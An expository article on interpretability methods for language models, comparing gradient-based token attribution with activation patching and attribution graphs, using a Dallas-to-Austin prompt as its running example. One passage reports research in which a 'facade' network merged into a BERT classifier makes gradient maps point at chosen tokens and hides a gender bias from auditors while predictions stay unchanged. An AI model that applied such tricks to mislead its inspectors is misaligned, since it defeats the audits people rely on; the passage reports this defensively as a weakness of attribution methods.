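| Output after replacing all of $h$ | no $h$ to change | 8 | 8 |

In the last two rows, the embedding stays at $(1, 1)$ and the new values of $h$ come from a run on the replacement token. Changing $h_1$ alone separates the two-step models, because $h_1$ is 2 for both tokens in one model but falls from 1 to 0 in the other. Replacing all of $h$ doesn't separate them, because everything that affects the output passes through $h$, and the result is the ordinary output for the replacement token. An internal change is therefore informative only if it leaves part of the internal state unchanged.

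The proof also holds for nonlinear models. If two networks give the same target value for every possible embedding, all their derivatives agree, and so do their ablation scores and integrated gradients. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced integrated gradients, formally requires this agreement and calls it implementation invariance. The requirement is sensible for a score that describes behaviour, but a score that meets it can't distinguish between two implementations of the same behaviour.

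Swaps can still rule out mechanisms that map inputs to outputs differently. If exchanging "zeroa" and "onea" reverses a classifier's verdict, the classifier can't simply be counting words. The proof concerns the mechanisms that would remain after every possible swap. In practice, an investigator tries a few dozen swaps, which leaves many more mechanisms in contention.

### What the norm discards

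A gradient norm also discards information about how a token's influence travels through the layers. In a transformer, each block adds its result to a running vector. With two such additions, the computation is

$$x_1 = x_0 + f_1(x_0), \qquad x_2 = x_1 + f_2(x_1)$$

Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the Jacobians of $f_1$ and $f_2$, the matrices of their derivatives. The derivative of the final vector with respect to the first is then

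$$(I + J_2)(I + J_1) = I + J_1 + J_2 + J_2J_1$$

Each term describes one path. The identity matrix $I$ is the path on which the embedding skips both blocks, $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the paths through one block, and $J_2J_1$ is the path through both. Each additional block doubles the number of terms, so a 16-layer transformer with two blocks per layer has $2^{32}$, or more than four billion. This count does not include the different routes that attention opens between positions.

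Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) used this expansion in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* to study networks whose layers add to a running vector. In a 110-layer network, most of the gradient came from paths only 10 to 34 layers deep. The total gradient wouldn't have shown this, because different path contributions can add up to the same total.

If one group of paths contributes $(3, 4)$ to a token's gradient and another contributes $(-3, -4)$, the token scores zero, even though either group alone would give it a score of 5. That zero is correct for the model as a whole, because a very small change to the embedding has opposite effects along the two groups of paths. But a token that no layer uses also scores zero. Scores above zero are ambiguous too. A token scores 5 if a single group of paths contributes $(3, 4)$, and also if one group contributes $(3,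 0)$ and another contributes $(0, 4)$.

The backward pass computes a gradient at every intermediate vector on its way to the embeddings. A researcher who kept those gradients could learn something about how influence divides between layers. Gradient-norm attribution keeps only the lengths of the gradients at the embeddings.

### Equal behaviour with different gradients

Two models can also behave identically but have different token scores. This is consistent with the first premise, because a model's "behaviour" usually means less than the full map from embeddings to target.

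Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) show in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that any function of the input can be added to every logit without changing the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The addition does change the gradient of each logit, by the gradient of the added function. For example, if the logit of "Austin" has the gradient $(3, 4)$ for some prompt token and the logit of "Houston" has $(0, 4)$, adding a function with the gradient $(-3, -4)$ to both turns these into $(0, 0)$ and $(-3, 0)$. The token's score for "Austin" falls from 5 to 0, although the model's output probabilities are the same as before.

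*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) reports a test on VGG19, an image classifier, in which a slight modification to the network left its final outputs unchanged but badly distorted the heat maps computed from its logits. Heat maps computed from its probabilities did not change.

Using log-probabilities or the difference between two logits as the target removes the problem, because the added function cancels. In the example, the gradient of the logit difference is $(3, 0)$ both before and after the function is added. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for interpretability at all. That may be too strict for models that nobody has tampered with, and they acknowledge that logit gradients in ordinary image classifiers are surprisingly orderly. They attribute this to training, which happens to make the logits reflect which images are common.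 When they strengthened this tendency in an image classifier, its gradients identified unimportant pixels better, but its accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%.

Two models can give the same log-probabilities for every real text and still have different gradients. Suppose each token's embedding $e$ is a single whole number, and the target is $F = e$. Adding $\sin(2\pi e)$ to $F$ changes nothing at whole numbers, so every token swap gives the same result as before. But the slope at every token rises from 1 to $1 + 2\pi$, or about 7.3. The gradient changes because it depends on the values of $F$ between tokens, which no text can reach.

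Srinivas and Fleuret describe a similar trick for the loss. Adding $\varepsilon \sin(mx)$ with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$ changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by 10. In *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, Srinivas recommends training models to be smooth, which rules out such oscillations and makes gradients less arbitrary, but this helps only people who can choose how to train the model.

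A developer could use this freedom to mislead an auditor. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, trained a small "facade" network whose predictions were nearly uniform but whose gradients were very large at chosen tokens. They merged it with a BERT classifier by placing the two sets of weights in separate blocks of larger matrices and adding the outputs. The facade dominated the merged model's gradients but had little effect on its predictions.

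The merged sentiment classifier made the same prediction as the original on 99% of texts. The first token had the highest score in 8.3% of texts in the original model and 99.5% in the merged model. These scores were absolute values of gradient × input, but the gradient norm was also misleading. A HotFlip search that picked the token with the highest norm typically began by replacing the first token. Switching from logits to log-probabilities would not have helped, because Wang and colleagues already used the gradient of the loss.

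Wang and colleagues also merged a facade with a classifier that they had deliberately trained on gender-imbalanced biographies to tell surgeons from physicians. In the original classifier, gender pronouns scored 15% above the average token. In the merged model, they scored 56% below it, although the classifier was almost as accurate as before. The manipulation had little effect on integrated gradients, because they depend on how much the output changes along a whole path. But when the team also trained the sentiment classifier to have small gradients, the first token ranked highest under integrated gradients in 48% of texts, up from 2%.

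Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a facade by accident, so these results matter most when a developer has something to hide. They also show that token scores can fail to reflect the mechanism behind an answer, because in the merged model one computation determines the answer and another determines which tokens get high scores.

### Inside the Dallas prompt

For Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to the Dallas prompt, a gradient map would presumably highlight "Dallas" and "capital" whether the model uses a direct association or first identifies Texas. Internal experiments can help distinguish these mechanisms. The table gives the answers each mechanism would produce if it worked perfectly and were the only one the model used.

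| Change | Direct association | Two steps through the state |
|---|---|---|
| "Houston" replaces "Dallas" | Austin | Austin |
| "Oakland" replaces "Dallas" | Sacramento | Sacramento |
| "largest city" replaces "capital" | Houston | Houston |
| California replaces Texas inside the model, with the text unchanged | Austin | Sacramento |

Only the internal change distinguishes the mechanisms, and it is harder to make than an edit to the prompt. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) explains the basic technique, activation patching, which takes three runs. In the first, the researcher runs the original prompt and saves all the intermediate vectors. The second uses an altered prompt without the relevant information, such as the one about Oakland. The third repeats one of these runs but replaces a single component's vector with the one from the other run. Putting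 an Oakland vector into the Dallas run tests whether the original vector was necessary for "Austin", and the reverse swap tests whether the Dallas vector is sufficient to restore that answer.

Patching the whole running vector at the position of "Dallas" wouldn't show which mechanism the model uses, for the same reason that replacing all of $h$ didn't. The vector from the other run might carry "Oakland" as well as "California", so the answer "Sacramento" could come from either mechanism. The researcher has to change the information about the state without changing the information about the city.

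Patching also needs a separate run for every vector. Ten tokens and 16 layers give 160 running vectors to test, and many more if the researcher wants to test individual attention heads. A gradient can estimate all the effects at once:

$$F(\text{patched}) - F(\text{original}) \approx (h' - h)\cdot\frac{\partial F}{\partial h}$$

Here $h$ is an intermediate vector from the original run and $h'$ is the one that replaces it. This is the first-order estimate for token swaps, applied inside the model, and curvature causes the same kind of error. Several of the automatic methods that Bayat Makou and colleagues review use gradients this way to find circuits. Gradients can therefore help in studying a mechanism, but token scores don't identify one because they take the gradient only at the embeddings and don't specify any internal change.

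Lindsey and colleagues separated the state from the city with an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influence one another on a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe how to build one in *Circuit Tracing*. They first train a replacement for the model's feed-forward blocks, made of features, most of them inactive at any given moment. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of about 235 active per token. For a particular prompt, they then hold the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values in the original model and add correction terms so that the output matches exactly.

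With those quantities fixed, each active feature has a simple linear effect on later ones. The influence of feature $s$ on feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is, and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct paths from $s$ to $t$ through attention heads and the running vector. This is again a sum over paths, but it stops at every feature. Influence that passes through "Texas" therefore stays separate from influence that bypasses it, whereas a token's gradient adds the two together. Ameisen and colleagues then remove the weakest connections, which typically cuts the number of features and other nodes by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by a fifth. Finally, a person groups features with similar meanings.

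For the Dallas prompt, the graph connected "Dallas" to "Texas", "capital" to a group of features that promote names of capitals, and both "Texas" and that group to "Austin". It also connected "Dallas" directly to "Austin". A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected the group that promotes capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened that group and left "Texas" largely unchanged. Without the "Dallas" features, the model named other state capitals, and without the group that promotes capitals, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

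Replacing the Texas features with California ones made the model answer "Sacramento", which a direct association alone can't easily explain. This result is strong evidence that the model has a step that represents the state and can control the answer.

The intervention doesn't measure how much of the ordinary answer comes from that step and how much from the shortcut. To suppress a feature, the researchers set it to a negative multiple of its original value, which is a more drastic change than switching it off. Ameisen and colleagues say they usually try the intervention at several layers and use the one with the largest effect. These choices are reasonable for testing whether a route exists, but they make the size of an effect hard to interpret.

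### Using simplicity to choose a mechanism

Researchers can narrow down the possible mechanisms by using what they know about the architecture and by preferring simple mechanisms to complicated ones, but more than one can still remain. In a transformer, "Dallas" can affect the final prediction only through attention, and the number of layers limits how many steps can follow one another. A direct association and a two-step route both fit easily within those limits.

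Lindsey and colleagues found several pathways operating side by side on almost every prompt they investigated, so choosing the simplest mechanism will often give an incomplete answer. Suppose a model has to answer five questions about the state of each of 1,000 American cities. Direct associations would require 5,000 entries, while the two-step route needs only 1,000 to link cities to states and 250 for the facts about the 50 states. Someone who assumed the model uses only the simpler route would correctly predict the Texas step but miss the direct shortcut the model also has.

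A mechanism found on one set of prompts may not apply even to similar prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) made several variants of the same task that differed only in surface features, such as prompt complexity, and extracted a circuit for each. Circuits from one variant often failed on another. One well-known task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". On this task, all three models tested had some pairs of variants whose circuits each failed on the other's prompts. The models may have used different mechanisms for prompts that most people would consider the same problem.

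### Ambiguity and error in internal methods

Internal evidence can be ambiguous too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Many different subsets of the network reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Within a single subset, the neurons' activity was consistent with several interpretations of them as logic gates. When the researchers instead began by proposing two different algorithms for XOR, the network's internal states matched both perfectly under intervention.

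This is a serious difficulty for anyone who expects internal methods to find a single true mechanism. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts what the model will do and lets people control it. That standard is reasonable, but it weakens the case for preferring internal explanations, because token scores can sometimes meet it too.

In larger models, some of the ambiguity is harmless. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and has to predict "D". They varied only how common the tokens were and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits for common and rare tokens had different connections, but circuits from one frequency range also worked on the others, so the differences did not establish that the models used two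 mechanisms. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

They conclude that the extraction method picks one of many interchangeable sets of connections. This is credible because they also trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference. Testing a circuit on other prompts therefore gives better evidence than comparing diagrams. For the same reason, the failed transfers between variants of a single task are more informative than the structural differences between their circuits.

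Some of the ambiguity comes from the word "mechanism" itself. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that an interpretation always depends on a level of abstraction, so one interpretation can fit many implementations, and one circuit can have several interpretations. For example, the two-step linear models encode the same information in $h$ differently, and someone who cares only about what $h$ represents could count them as one mechanism. If only inputs and outputs matter, all three linear models are the same. Gradient norms and swaps can help identify the mechanism only at this coarsest level. Internal methods can help at finer levels, provided the researcher specifies which level they mean.

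Labels for internal features can mislead people in much the same way as highlighted words. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders, which break intermediate vectors into features, to Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and to versions of the same models with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each feature, and an automatic test measured how well the description predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained ones.

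A network with random weights hasn't learned to do anything, so a feature can have a good description without being part of a learned computation. In trained models, though, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts, while features in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. For the Dallas prompt, the label "Texas" would be weak evidence by itself. The answer "Sacramento" is much stronger because it came from changing the features and observing the original model's output.

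Attribution graphs also have weaknesses. Ameisen and colleagues tested their best replacement for a small 18-layer model on prompts that the original completed correctly but without high confidence. The replacement's top prediction matched the original's only half the time. The correction terms make the two models' outputs match for a given prompt, but they don't guarantee that the replacement uses the same mechanism. When the researchers made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew with each further layer.

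The method can also skip steps. A cross-layer feature can contribute to every later layer, so a single feature may replace a chain of computations. One hand-built test network computed "exactly one of $a$ and $b$, and exactly one of $c$ and $d$" in two stages. A trained replacement reproduced every output but computed it in one stage. For the Dallas prompt, this bias would tend to hide the step through Texas and exaggerate the shortcut, so it can't explain why the step appeared.

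Attribution graphs also don't explain why a model attends to a particular word, because the method takes the attention weights as given. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally", but not to the likely reason the model attended to it, which is that it also followed "Aunt". On this prompt, the graph shows little more than a good token map would.

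Internal methods also take far more resources. Training the replacement model requires a lot of compute, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that, when the method works, an experienced person needs one to two hours to understand a graph, plus time for follow-up experiments.

### When the mechanism makes a difference

For many tasks, such as removing a shortcut from a classifier's training data, people only need to know which inputs an output depends on. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list the question of when people need mechanistic understanding among the field's open problems. They also consider it unclear whether current internal methods are good enough to catch the dangerous failures that behavioural tests miss.

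*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says a mechanistic explanation must describe internal variables and causal pathways, predict new examples and be testable by intervention. It calls saliency maps useful clues that don't meet this standard by themselves. The definition doesn't prove that anyone needs such an explanation, but the requirement to predict new examples helps identify when the mechanism matters in practice.

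Editing the model is one such case. Suppose Texas moved its capital to Houston, and a developer edited the model's link from Texas to its capital. The edit would correct answers reached through the two-step route, whether the question was about Dallas, Fort Worth or any other Texan city. But the direct association between Dallas and Austin would remain, and could still produce the old answer. The developer could not have used highlights or token swaps to find out beforehand whether correcting one fact would be enough.
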